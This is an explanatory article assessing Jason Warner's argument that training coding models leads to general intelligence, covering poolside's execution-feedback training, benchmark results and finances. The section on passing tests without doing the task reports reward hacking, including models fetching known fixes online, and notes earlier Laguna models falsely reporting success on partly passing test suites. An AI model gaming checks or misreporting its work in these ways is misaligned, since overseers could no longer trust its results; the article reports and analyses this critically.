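# Jason Warner's case that coding models are the road to AGI

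## Who is Jason Warner, and how did GitHub lead to poolside?

Jason Warner, former chief technology officer of the code-hosting company GitHub, argues that the most direct road to artificial general intelligence is to train a model to write software. A computer can test the model's code by running it, and the results can be used to correct the model repeatedly without a person grading each attempt.

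In 2023 Warner and Eiso Kant, a serial entrepreneur, founded poolside to act on the idea. The company's core belief, Warner said on the Tessl podcast *GitHub CoPilot to Poolside* (2024), is that AI will reach "true human level reasoning and planning" in software before it does in any other field.

### The basic ideas

A language model is a program that continues documents. John Berryman, a researcher on GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, explained in a history of the product by GitHub (2023) that the model is given partial documents in training and learns to complete them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Code is text, so a model trained on enough of it will finish a half-written function much as it would finish a half-written letter.

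Completing documents teaches a model to produce what people would probably have written, which may be wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In poolside's version, reinforcement learning from code execution feedback (RLCEF), the score comes from building, running and testing the model's code.

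A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. In their November conference talk, *AGI*, poolside's co-chief executives, Kant and Warner (2025), had the company's agent rewrite a database from Ada, a language Warner associated with satellites and critical infrastructure, into the newer language Rust. The agent produced about 1,150 lines and the commands to build them. Kant then created a table, stored a record and retrieved it. When he found that the up arrow did not recall earlier commands, he asked the agent to add that feature, and it picked a library, edited the files and wrote a script to test the change. The demonstration gives an idea of how the agent works through a task, but it was a light test because nobody compared the two databases in any depth.

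Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, but loosely it means an AI that can do the tasks humans can. *Every young worker can have an ‘infinitely patient, senior’ leader sitting beside* (Pringle, 2025) reports that Warner, then poolside's CEO, defined it at a Fortune conference in London on 7 May 2025 as the point "when an AI can basically do the equivalent information work for a person". He counted the language model "plus some systems" around it, and added that the definition did not imply replacing anyone. His definition is less demanding than the loose one because it leaves out manual work and lets tools make up for what the model lacks. He thought AI could meet it within three years, or by about the spring of 2028.

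### From code host to platform

Warner's background is in running engineering organisations, not machine-learning research. He learned to program at 17, on a high-school placement at IBM. At the software company Canonical, he oversaw product engineering for the desktop and phone versions of Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. He then became vice president of engineering at Heroku, a cloud service for running applications. He joined GitHub in 2017 and left in 2021 for the venture capital firm Redpoint. He and Kant incubated poolside there, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Jason Warner*. In a 2022 episode of The Stack Overflow Podcast, *How a very average programmer became GitHub's CTO*, he rated himself an average developer and an excellent architect who tended to think about large systems, whether of computers or of people.

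Warner usually says that he joined GitHub as chief technology officer, and Trusted Insight (2021) repeated this when he left, but GitHub used a different title when he joined. In June 2018 GitHub's leadership page listed him as Senior Vice President of Technology, and Lanham (2019), in *Jason Warner, SVP of Technology at Github, Joins the Cypress.io Board*, still gave him that title on 21 May 2019. By late July 2020 GitHub listed him as Chief Technology Officer, so his title changed sometime in the fourteen months between.

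Warner explained in Modern CTO Podcast's *Jason Warner Returns!* from 2020 that the older title "in GitHub's history also meant CTO". That seems fair, but the two jobs were very different in ways that matter for the Copilot story. As senior vice president he ran product, engineering, security and support. He told the podcast Dev Interrupted in February 2022 that around 800 of GitHub's roughly 1,000 employees reported to him when Microsoft bought the company in 2018. As CTO he ran a small office that explored ideas three or more years away from becoming products, and he warned people to expect more failures than successes.

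When Warner arrived, programmers used GitHub to store code and collaborate on it. He planned to turn it into an "end to end software development platform infused by intelligence", as he told Dare to Disrupt, a Penn State alumni podcast, in 2024. "End to end" meant covering every step from writing code to releasing it, including building, testing and security checks.

The first half of that phrase matches what he said at the time. In Screaming in the Cloud's *What GitHub Can Give to Microsoft with Jason Warner*, recorded in 2021 while he was still CTO, he said the biggest misconception about GitHub was that it was a code host. He said it had added a package service, an automation tool called Actions, security features, and Codespaces, an online development environment. He didn't mention AI, though he may have kept quiet about Copilot because it was still unannounced or very new. The words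 "infused by intelligence" come from his later recollections.

His attempt to buy Kant's company is the best evidence that he meant it early on. By Warner's account in the 2025 talk, Kant already had working code completion in 2017. It ran on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had only just appeared. Warner said on Dare to Disrupt that he wanted the company "to become the AI inside of GitHub". Kant refused, but the two kept talking for years about what neural networks might come to mean, and became friends.

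Few others at GitHub seem to have thought the time was right. Albert Ziegler, an engineer in its research group, GitHub Next, recalled in GitHub's history that someone would bring up general-purpose code generation every six months or so, and the answer was always that the models were not good enough. Microsoft's case for buying GitHub did contain "a little paragraph" about AI, but Thomas Dohmke, who worked on the deal and later became GitHub's chief executive, described it in Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* as more of a moonshot than a proper idea.

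### Who made Copilot

Copilot suggests code inside the editor while a programmer types. It grew out of a video call in June 2020, after OpenAI had given GitHub early access to its language model GPT-3. Oege de Moor, who then led GitHub Next, typed requests into the model while colleagues watched. According to Dohmke's account, summarised by AI Engineer (2024), the model produced JavaScript with the curly braces in the right places, and it also produced Python when asked.

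The researchers then collected programming exercises from GitHub's engineers to test the model. At first it solved about half of them. By August, after OpenAI had tuned it for code, it solved 92 percent of the exercises, according to Dohmke, and 52 percent of a harder set in which it had to fill in functions from real open-source projects. That month de Moor and several colleagues circulated an internal paper called *An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?* In *The AI Evolution*, Mario Rodriguez (2023), a GitHub vice president, named the paper as a catalyst for the product. He also recalled a failed attempt to put the model into pull requests, where programmers review each other's changes. The team prototyped a question-and-answer chatbot too, but forgot about it after trying the model in the editor.

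Nat Friedman was GitHub's chief executive through all of this. He had come up with the idea of buying GitHub while at Microsoft. He ran the company for three years, until Dohmke succeeded him in November 2021, as GitHub (2021) announced. Warner names Friedman and de Moor among the people he worked with on the platform.

Warner appears to have been Copilot's sponsor. He said on Dev Interrupted that it was "the last thing that we incubated in the office of the CTO", and his biography at the investment firm Inovia, *Jason Warner*, also says he "incubated" it. Aftandilian (2024), in *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)*, credits GitHub Next, working with OpenAI. These accounts probably describe the same small part of the company, since Dohmke describes GitHub Next as a group that expects to throw most of its ideas away, and Warner describes his office in much the same way. GitHub's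 2023 history does not mention Warner, but it also leaves out de Moor and Friedman, so the omission is weak evidence about his role.

Warner's later statement about when Copilot began is harder to accept. On Dare to Disrupt, he said the "very first version" of Copilot was already in development when Microsoft bought GitHub. But Microsoft announced that purchase in June 2018, two years before anyone at GitHub had tried GPT-3, and the Copilot that developers know began in 2020. He may have had some earlier experiment in mind.

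GitHub released Copilot as a technical preview in June 2021, and by 8 July the press was reporting Warner's move to Redpoint. Copilot became generally available in June 2022, nearly a year after he had left, so he wasn't involved in running it as a business.

### Saving seconds

Warner said he had always thought of Copilot as a way to save time, though at first it saved only "milliseconds or seconds, because it was fancy code completion". Newer systems saved minutes or tens of minutes, he said, and he expected the savings to grow as models did more of the work by themselves. On this view, autocomplete and an autonomous programmer are on the same scale, with Copilot near the bottom.

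He said this in 2024, when he had a company to promote. He had claimed much less closer to the time. In February 2022 he described Copilot on Dev Interrupted as "kind of the artificial intelligence code editor" and said it was a lot of fun to have worked on. Asked in the same conversation what would define the next ten years, he talked about security and compliance, products that win over users before they reach a sales team, and American hardware manufacturing, but not AI. A few months later, on The Stack Overflow Podcast, he picked cross-border payments in cryptocurrency, real-time data systems and edge computing, which moves processing closer to the user, as exciting technologies, and again left out AI.

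People still at GitHub made bolder forecasts. Dohmke said in June 2022 that Copilot was writing 40 percent of the code in files where developers had switched it on, and that he expected 80 percent within five years. If Warner already believed that coding models led to general intelligence, he had not yet said so publicly.

### "A job not done"

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Anthropic's work around the same time, led Warner and Kant to reconsider starting a company. Warner told Newcomer (2023), in *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million for Foundation Model Code*, that they worked out the idea of a frontier AI company that would train on code while recording their podcast, *Developing Leadership*. Redpoint led the first investment, and Warner stepped back from his job there to run poolside.

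Warner told Newcomer, "We are going after narrow AGI through software and code." The plan was to reach human level in one field and then expand to others, though "narrow AGI" is an odd name for it because the G stands for general. He said OpenAI was the only competitor he thought about. He called Copilot an "interface" and said poolside would be a "subsystem", the model underneath, and that GitHub might become a customer.

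That distinction marks a break with how GitHub had built Copilot. GitHub supplied the editor integration and the knowledge of developers, and OpenAI supplied the model. Dohmke defended the arrangement, saying that GitHub had always relied on partners for parts of its technology, from data centres to open-source libraries, and that doing so here let it move fast. He was also sure that some colleagues would have preferred GitHub to have its own model. Warner and Kant wanted their own too, and set out to train one from scratch. They made reinforcement learning central from the beginning, a choice Kant remembers as contrarian.

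Warner described poolside to Dare to Disrupt as a continuation of his GitHub years, "a job not done". He said GitHub was making a lot of money inside Microsoft, but the product was "starting to get stagnant again" and lacked a vision of where software was going. He did not blame Microsoft. He was not a founder of GitHub, and he thought people at a company that has been sold cannot get angry when the new owner changes direction.

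This verdict comes from a rival, and GitHub could have disputed it. By October 2024 Copilot had 1.8 million paying users, according to Aftandilian, and GitHub Next had already built a successor, Copilot Workspace. But Warner had something more radical in mind than a better assistant. He expected autonomous software development within a couple of years, followed by what he called ephemeral software. An AI would write such a program on the spot for a single purpose, such as blocking one attack on a network or passing one piece of information between two systems, and then throw it away.

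## Why would learning to write software lead to general intelligence?

Warner made his fullest case on the podcast SuperDataScience in early 2024, before poolside had released a model. He said that building software takes planning and reasoning, and that the best developers can hold a large system in their heads while they change one piece of it. He also thought language models moved towards intelligence faster when they had some structure to work with, and gave Google DeepMind's geometry system, AlphaGeometry, as an example. Mathematics and physics have structure too, but software has far more data. He concluded that software was at least as viable a starting point as general-purpose training, and probably faster and cheaper.

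Together with his joint statements with Kant, this makes an argument with four premises:

1. Software runs much of the world.
2. A computer can check code by running it.
3. Those checks supply training data beyond what people have written.
4. The skills a model learns this way carry over to other fields.

On Dare to Disrupt in 2024, Warner said that "software rules everything in our world". He expected skill at software to serve general purposes more than the reverse, and thought people were wrong to expect general-purpose models to take over software.

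Software runs much of the world, which on its own shows that coding models will have customers, not that learning to code leads to general intelligence. Electricity runs even more of the world, and few people would expect a model trained on power grids to become generally intelligent. Poolside's *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*, a post from April 2026, gives a better reason to connect coding with general intelligence. Most AI agents act through a fixed set of tools that somebody defined in advance. An agent that writes and runs code can combine actions and build its own tools, so in principle it can work in any field where the work passes through a computer.

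The argument depends mostly on the premise that skill at software carries over to other fields. Without it, the argument leads only to an excellent programmer. Warner and Kant state the premise with little hedging in *Poolside's journey to AGI*: "Mastering software generalizes to being able to think and reason and plan". Their plan is for Poolside to first help developers build software, then let anyone build it by having the AI lead and people assist, and finally extend the same abilities to all other fields. The last step is slightly at odds with the premise, because abilities that generalise by themselves shouldn't need a separate stage of work.

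In early 2024 Warner thought AGI was "likely not going to come from this wave" of models, and he expected a different architecture at some point. But by May 2025 he estimated that AI able to do a person's information work was about three years away. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length came out in between, which may have changed his mind. His 2025 definition of AGI was also fairly modest, so he may have meant different things by the term each time.

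### From a repository to a better model

Warner told SuperDataScience that poolside had taken about 50,000 real projects out of its initial training data and kept them for RLCEF. Each task needed a description of the problem in ordinary language, the code and the tests. Abadji, Abdin and colleagues (2026), in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, describe how the method worked two years later, for the first models in poolside's Laguna family:

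1. **Repository and task.** A program picks a commit, which is a recorded change to a codebase, from a public repository. It turns the commit into a problem to solve and hides the tests. It keeps the task only if the human programmer's change passes those tests and an empty answer fails them.
2. **Sandbox.** The system starts a container, an isolated environment in which the model can run commands without affecting anything else.
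3. **Attempts.** The model tries the same task several times. In each attempt it reads files, edits them and runs commands over many turns.
4. **Build and tests.** The system runs the project's own test suite on the result.
5. **Score.** An attempt that passes earns 1 and one that fails earns 0. Small penalties apply to malformed commands and to giving up too early.
6. **Update.** The training procedure makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

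The aim is to find the model settings, θ, that give the highest expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, τ) ]

Here x is a task from the pool, τ is an attempt by the model with settings θ, and r is the score. E is the average over all possible tasks and attempts.

This simple example, which is not poolside's published recipe, shows how the results of a model's attempts determine the direction of the update. Suppose the model tries a task eight times and passes twice. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each pass +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then pushes the model fairly strongly towards what it did in each successful attempt and weakly away from what it did in each failed one. Nobody has to identify which line of code made the difference. Over enough tasks, habits that tend to lead to success should be reinforced, and the effects of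 chance choices should cancel out.

Poolside's own calculation compares each attempt with an average of the others that gives more weight to longer attempts. If all eight attempts were equally long, a pass would get about +0.86 and a failure about −0.29. In both versions, eight passes or eight failures produce only zeros, so the model learns nothing from them. Abadji and colleagues therefore dropped tasks that the starting model always or never solved, and sampled the harder remaining ones more often.

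The scale is large, though poolside's figures count different things. The commit pipeline kept 30,000 to 60,000 tasks from about 236,000 commits. The platform for running code covered about a million repositories and ran several thousand containers at a time. *poolside's journey to AGI*, a later statement signed by Wang, Zinov and colleagues, including Kant and Warner, refers to "millions of coding environments".

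Warner overstated poolside's role when he said on Dare to Disrupt that it had "pioneered" the technique. Le, Wang and colleagues used the same basic idea in *CodeRL*, published in 2022, the year before Warner and Kant founded the company. They trained a model on programming problems with a reward that depended on whether its program compiled, ran and passed unit tests. Poolside can fairly claim to have tackled a much harder version, because its agents work through whole repositories, while the *CodeRL* model wrote short, self-contained programs.

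### Does checking create new data?

Wang and colleagues borrow a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and call web text the fossil fuel of AI because the supply of difficult, high-quality material is finite. They compare data from a model's own trial and error to renewable energy. A model can attempt one task a thousand times, and each attempt produces a record of what worked without a person having to write it.

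This seems right but incomplete. The published training recipe still depends heavily on human work. The first two Laguna models both began with ordinary training on more than 30 trillion tokens, much of it web text and human-written code. They then learned to act as agents by imitation, partly from attempts by an open-source "teacher" model. Reinforcement learning came last, and people had written most of the repositories and tests it used.

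Synthetic data, or model-generated training material, has a similar dependence. Warner and Kant suspected that all training data would eventually become synthetic. It made up about 13 percent of the training mix for Laguna XS.2, according to poolside, which used it to build on natural data rather than replace it. Much of the work was rewriting existing documents as questions and answers, dialogues or lists.

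The best reply is that people need to supply only the starting material. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) describes tasks in which a later model repairs bugs that Poolside inserted into working code, or reconstructs files that the company deleted. In software, where the test suite already exists, one repository can yield many such tasks. This approach helps much less in fields where nobody has written the equivalent of a test suite.

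### What poolside's models can do

Kant and Warner used an earlier agent, Malibu, to convert a database from Ada to Rust on stage, but the demonstration did not show whether the new database behaved like the old one. Yet translation is one of the easier jobs to check, because the old program supplies the right answers. A tester could send both versions the same queries and compare the results. Kant also asked for a poem about the changes and said the models were good for bedtime stories, but this is weak evidence of general ability.

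Laguna S 2.1 is a better test. Poolside started training it on 22 May 2026 and released it 60 days later, on 21 July. It has 118 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and uses 8 billion of them for each token. It can process up to a million tokens at once.

The model's initial training data was the same as for the smaller Laguna XS 2.1, so poolside attributes most of the improvement to later training. This stage used 409,000 environments, including 168,000 for software engineering and 83,000 for terminal work. Poolside gave the model more time and more turns per task. It also ran the same prompts in several agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, so that the model would not depend on any one of them. Pengming Wang, the company's co-head of applied research, said the team had not necessarily added "more intelligence" but had improved behaviours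 such as checking work and persisting after a setback. Earlier Laguna models would report success when only part of a test suite passed.

The scores below, which poolside compiled in July, are percentages of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench consists of long command-line jobs, SWE-Bench Pro uses problems from real codebases, and DeepSWE has longer tasks that are hard to partially solve.

| Model | Parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
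| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 70.2 | 59.4 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1.6 trillion | 64.0 | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 88.3 | – | 69.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 88.0 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 88.8 | – | 73.0 |

Laguna is a very good model for its size. The comparison with DeepSeek on DeepSWE probably makes it look better than it is, since DeepSeek's 9 percent is oddly low for a model that does respectably on the other two tests. Laguna trails the leaders by 18 or 19 points on Terminal-Bench and by about 30 on DeepSWE. It also relies on long reasoning, and its DeepSWE score falls to 16.5 when its thinking mode is off.

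Poolside reports that in some unfamiliar harnesses the model uses a tool as it was defined in poolside's own harness, ignoring the definition it has been given. The model also sometimes produces invalid formatting when one structure is nested inside another, and it can think for far too long, especially about competition mathematics. The problem with unfamiliar tools matters most for Warner's argument, because a model that misuses a slightly different terminal tool has not fully generalised even within programming.

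### Do the skills transfer?

Some of the most useful evidence comes from poolside's work on choosing training data. Abadji and colleagues trained about 60 small models on different blends of text and code, and used the results to predict which blend would score best on coding, mathematics and general knowledge. When they tried the winning blend on a model with 3 billion parameters, it scored 39 percent higher than their hand-designed blend on a coding test they had not optimised for, and 25 percent higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. But it scored 6.8 percent lower on a set of science questions that the team classed as common sense, and about 1 percent lower on three other commonsense tests.

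The mathematics gain may not come from transfer, because mathematics was one of the targets. Poolside reported that mathematical ability benefited mainly from varied mathematical web pages, and that scientific knowledge was associated with academic and educational text. If code taught general reasoning very effectively, one would expect it to contribute more to both. The finished Laguna XS.2 base model shows a similar pattern, beating Qwen3.5, a general model of similar size, by 29.3 to 24.4 on a coding test but losing 53.0 to 62.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

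Warner could answer that these results concern models learning to complete documents, and that he is relying on reinforcement learning instead. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled study of reinforcement learning that trained models with checkable rewards in six areas and measured how training in one affected the others. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in their initial training, when they were trained on a different area. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when they were trained on that same area.

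So transfer is real but uneven, and it seems to depend on what the model already partly knows. Poolside's researchers don't appear to rely on it. They used material other than agent work for about 22 percent of one training stage, to keep the model from forgetting other skills, and they kept mathematics problems in the reinforcement learning for a similar reason.

There are more encouraging cases. Poolside gave Laguna S 2.1 a question that Paul Erdős and three colleagues had asked in 1975. Write B(k) for the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. Can products of these numbers, with all the k's different, be equal in only finitely many ways? The model worked for 68 minutes in a sandbox without Python, did its experiments in the language Perl, and found an infinite family of equal products. The first member is

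B(11) · B(14) · B(18) · B(22) = B(12) · B(13) · B(17) · B(23)

so the answer to the question is no. GPT-5.2 Pro had settled it in January 2026 with a different family, after Laguna's training data ended. The run cost about nine cents, according to The Decoder, in *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*. A model built for programming had used programming to do research mathematics, which is what Warner's argument predicts. But poolside had also trained its models on mathematics, and mathematics shares with code the convenience that a computer can check much of it.

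Biology is further from software. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. This supports the idea that models can use code to work in other fields. It is weaker support for the idea that software should come first, because the GPT-6 models are general-purpose, and specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

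A weaker version of Warner's premise is still fairly plausible. A model may not learn chemistry or law by learning to program, but if it already knows something about them, programming lets it calculate, search and test its ideas. Since Warner's definition of AGI allows for a language model "plus some systems", this ability might be enough for his purposes.

The work that no program can score would still remain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Plenty of information work is open-ended, such as deciding whether a strategy is wise or a contract is fair. Warner touched on this difficulty in May 2025 while praising AI as a tutor for new programmers. Pringle quotes him as saying that other domains have "none of that discrete discernible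 feedback".

Poolside's answer is to "decompress" the web. Most documents record a conclusion without the thinking that led to it. Wang and colleagues want a model to try different lines of thought and learn from those that best explain the text. If this works, almost any good document could become practice material, largely removing the need for a test suite. In July 2026 poolside said it was still developing the idea, and offered the release of Laguna S 2.1 as evidence only for its bet on coding.

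### Passing the test without doing the task

Even in software, checking is less reliable than Warner's argument requires. He called software "almost fully deterministic", leaving some room for taste, but a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. A model trained to pass the tests may find ways to pass that the writers didn't foresee, which is called reward hacking. The training calculation doesn't detect this, so if one of the two passing attempts in the illustration had cheated, it would have received the same +0.75 as the legitimate one.

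GSO is a benchmark that tests whether models can make real codebases run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, by GSO's makers, reports that up to 30 percent of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests missed.

Poolside ran into a milder form of this with Laguna S 2.1. It used a language model, calibrated on human-labelled examples, to flag suspect evaluation attempts. Early in the later stages of training, this judge flagged under 2 percent of attempts, but the figure later rose above 50 percent on the SWE-bench family of tests. The model had been finding the original fixes online and applying them. Poolside argues, reasonably, that this is good behaviour in practice, since a working programmer should use an existing solution. But the score then measures skill at searching more than skill at programming. An extra instruction not to use solutions found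 online brought the rate below 2 percent on most tests. Poolside can also block parts of the network during training.

Patches like these may get harder to keep up with as the training broadens. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is awkward for poolside, which hopes to reach generality by adding more kinds of environment. The hopeful reply is that checking one's work and planning ahead are also useful everywhere, so variety should favour them too. Which of these strategies benefits more will probably depend on how often cheating earns reward, and therefore on the quality of the tests.

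### The truck and the sedan

Warner told SuperDataScience that GPT-4 was like a Toyota Camry, a fine family sedan that programmers were using to haul hay because nothing else was on sale. Poolside's strategy was to build the first truck. He expected the two models to become more different, and said poolside's would be the best in the world for software development.

By July 2026, poolside's Laguna S 2.1 ranked eleventh of the 22 models the company listed for Terminal-Bench, behind general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. This counts against the claim that general-purpose AI would have to wait for a specialist model to master software.

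The obvious defence is that Laguna is small. Kimi K3 has more than 20 times as many parameters, and a larger Laguna was already in training. The contrast between specialists and generalists was also never as sharp as the car analogy suggests. Warner told the same podcast that models trained only on code made little sense except for autocomplete, and about a quarter of Laguna XS.2's initial training mix was ordinary web text. The generalists had also moved towards poolside's approach, and by November 2025 Kant no longer thought the company's early bet on reinforcement learning was contrarian. Warner and Kant may therefore have been right about the training method but wrong that a specialist would benefit most from it.

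## How few companies can stay in the race, and what happened to poolside?

On Dare to Disrupt in 2024, Warner said that only three things mattered in frontier AI, the business of building the most capable models: energy, chips and the models themselves. He considered most other things negligible for the next decade. Poolside's founding memo contained much the same list, according to *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Kant.

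By Warner's count, fewer than 15 companies in the world had a cluster of more than 10,000 H100s or H200s, Nvidia's leading chips for training models at the time. Four or perhaps five of them were startups, including poolside. He didn't list the others, so the count is hard to check. Having such a cluster also shows that a company could afford to try, but is little evidence that it would succeed. In June 2025, he and Kant went further. *'Alien Intelligence'* (Konrad, 2025) reports their view that the players in the race to AGI were by then pretty much set.

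Warner thought most companies should stay out of the race. In March 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that nobody should build a foundation model, a large model that can support many products, without believing that intelligence is the most important commodity in the world, on a par with electricity. Everyone else should build applications on somebody else's model, as EMEA Tribune's *Poolside CEO says most companies shouldn’t build foundation models* recounts. Warner had a commercial interest in this advice because he sold a model, but the costs support it. Kant put the roughly 10,000 H200s that poolside used for research at $150 million to $200 million of computing a year. At that rate, $500 million would cover about three years of computing, with nothing left for salaries.

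Warner said poolside was on "the same treadmill" as every other AI company and would need ever larger clusters, but that RLCEF would give it some advantage. The small company also tried to compete by specialising. The founders told Bronsdon (2025), in *First Code, Then AGI*, that about a third of the way through training they began to bias their models heavily towards software. They said they could have made general-purpose models by turning "a couple of dials", and described the choice as one about where to use limited computing power.

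This plan is vulnerable because a better method helps a small company only until its richer rivals adopt it. Warner said in May 2025 that the early bet on reinforcement learning looked "more than prescient", but by then the larger labs were making the same bet with more chips. Kant told Konrad that one breakthrough could "turn the tables on everyone". It might, but if others could copy the breakthrough, poolside's lead would be temporary, and poolside would still need the chips to use it.

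### Money and difficult customers

Before incorporating poolside, Warner and Kant talked with a large cloud provider about a deal like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. The provider would have supplied the computing power, and Warner remembered talk of a 49–51 split. The deal never happened, but the company took its name from the talks, after one of the provider's executives suggested moving the conversation poolside so that colleagues wouldn't overhear. Kant said in Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a podcast from July 2026, that the name reminds them never to round down their ambitions.

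Without such a partner, they had to raise the money from investors, starting with the $26 million round of 2023. In October 2024 they raised another $500 million from investors including Nvidia, according to Çıtak's *Nvidia may pour $1 billion into Poolside as part of $2B mega-round*. The company was worth $3 billion on paper. Konrad put the total raised by June 2025 at $626 million, so about $100 million came from other funding. Kant recalled spending most investor meetings during the $500 million round arguing that language models were more than "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together without understanding them.

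Warner said in Las Vegas that a company going after intelligence should also go after the hardest environment to sell into, which for poolside meant defence and government. He told Bronsdon that poolside had started with systems where mistakes are serious, such as "money movement, MRI machines, drone software". He compared this to NP-hard problems in computer science, where a fast method for one would also give a fast method for a huge range of others. The analogy is a bit generous, because a product that satisfies a defence ministry may still be far too cumbersome for a small business.

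The strategy did suit poolside's technology. Warner didn't want to ask customers to trust him with their source code, so poolside installed its model behind the customer's own firewall. TBPN Digest describes versions for government clouds, networks with no outside connection, and workstations in military vehicles. Warner and Kant told Konrad that they had customers in defence, finance, manufacturing, software and the public sector, but would not name them or give revenue figures, so it is hard to say how well the product sold.

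### Forty thousand chips

Warner said in 2024 that poolside would eventually have to build data centres. On 15 October 2025 he and Kant announced Project Horizon, a two-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas. Their joint post, quoted by the American Public Power Association, said that CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, would supply poolside with more than 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, starting in December 2025. CoreWeave would also lease the first 250 megawatts of the campus for 15 years, with another 500 megawatts reserved for expansion.

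In the announcement, reported by Converge Digest, Kant said a frontier company needed to be "vertically integrated from dirt to intelligence". He thought the real shortage was of buildings that already had power. A year earlier, a company could find 50 megawatts within six to nine months. By late 2025, getting 250 megawatts meant signing a 15-year lease worth billions of dollars and waiting up to two years. Poolside planned to get around this by having the electrical, cooling and computing equipment built in factories and trucked to the site. Each new hall would add two megawatts, enough for about 1,000 chips, so the first phase could have held around 125,000.

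In November 2025 Warner, by then co-CEO, and Kant described these plans on stage. According to the write-up of their talk, Kant said that a lack of computing power had held their models back and that more than 40,000 GB300s were coming online. Warner said the company was starting construction in Texas and that its next models would be available early in 2026 through poolside's own service and Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers.

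Poolside had not yet raised the money for the chips. It was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, four times the previous year's, and Çıtak reported that Nvidia might invest as much as $1 billion. Poolside described what happened next in an August 2026 letter to its investors, and Latent Space published long extracts. The company had had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise the $2 billion for a cluster due in January. "We didn't close it in time, and we lost the cluster," the founders wrote.

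Kant's statement in November was probably an honest forecast, since the six weeks may not have run out when he made it. The October post is harder to defend, because he and Warner wrote that the CoreWeave agreement "secures both our immediate and long-term compute needs" when the immediate part depended on $2 billion they didn't have. They also couldn't easily find replacement compute, because buyers had already taken the whole 2026 supply of GB300s, according to TBPN Digest.

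### Open weights, Europe and China

In January 2026 poolside spun out its data-centre business as a separate firm, Poolside Infrastructure Company. Around the same time, Warner and Kant began discussing whether to release their models' weights, which led to the first Laguna models in April. Kant told Latent Space that they had originally wanted to be the first company to reach AGI, but had become uneasy about a future where a handful of companies made all the world's AI. He said he would rather live in a world with 100 foundation-model companies than one with five, even if poolside were one of the five.

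This is very different from saying that the race's players are set. The two positions are compatible, because one is a forecast and the other a wish, but the change also suited poolside's circumstances. Kant said the decision was easy because poolside was not at the frontier, and that with more capital and higher expectations it probably could not have changed its mind. He also admitted that the company did not fully know how to make a business out of models that anyone can download.

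Chinese companies had released many of the best open-weight models, and poolside pitched Laguna as the West's answer to the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Kant argued for more suppliers because every developer gives its models different behaviours and biases, some unintended, so countries and companies should be able to choose a provider they trust.

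That is a reasonable argument, but open weights already solve part of the problem. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't need to send its data to China, and nobody in China can switch the model off. The remaining argument for a Western model is that a Chinese developer could have trained in a bias or a weakness that the bank can't easily find. Poolside's published research on how it trained Laguna does more to address that concern than the company's nationality does. Laguna S 2.1 was also only partly competitive with Chinese models on performance, since it beat DeepSeek's model on poolside's coding tests but lost clearly to Kimi K3.

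These are Kant's arguments and the company's pitch. Warner himself has said very little in public about Europe, China or Western competitiveness. In February 2022 he named American hardware manufacturing as one of the things that would define the next decade. On Dare to Disrupt he talked about nation states attacking the networks of large companies, but didn't name any. He didn't say in either case whether the West is ahead or what it should do. His choice of defence customers isn't good evidence of a view either, because he explained it as a way of taking on the hardest problems.

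Poolside's presence in Paris isn't much evidence of his views on Europe either. In May 2025 Pringle described the company as based in both San Francisco and Paris. When a Latent Space host said it had started in Europe, Kant corrected him, saying it had been American "from day zero". The founders had decided not to hire researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area because they expected intense competition for talent there. They looked everywhere else, from Serbia to Taiwan, and opened offices in Paris and London. On this account, poolside chose Paris because it was a good place to hire people, not as a bet on European AI. A company that sells to defence customers does have a reason to stress that it is American, but the explanation fits how poolside hired.

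### The Nvidia deal

Poolside still seemed to be expanding in July 2026. Kant said on the podcast that the company was hiring for every kind of research and engineering role, and that a new, much larger medium-sized Laguna model had just begun a 39-day training run. According to Forkast, news of the Nvidia deal broke on 20 August.

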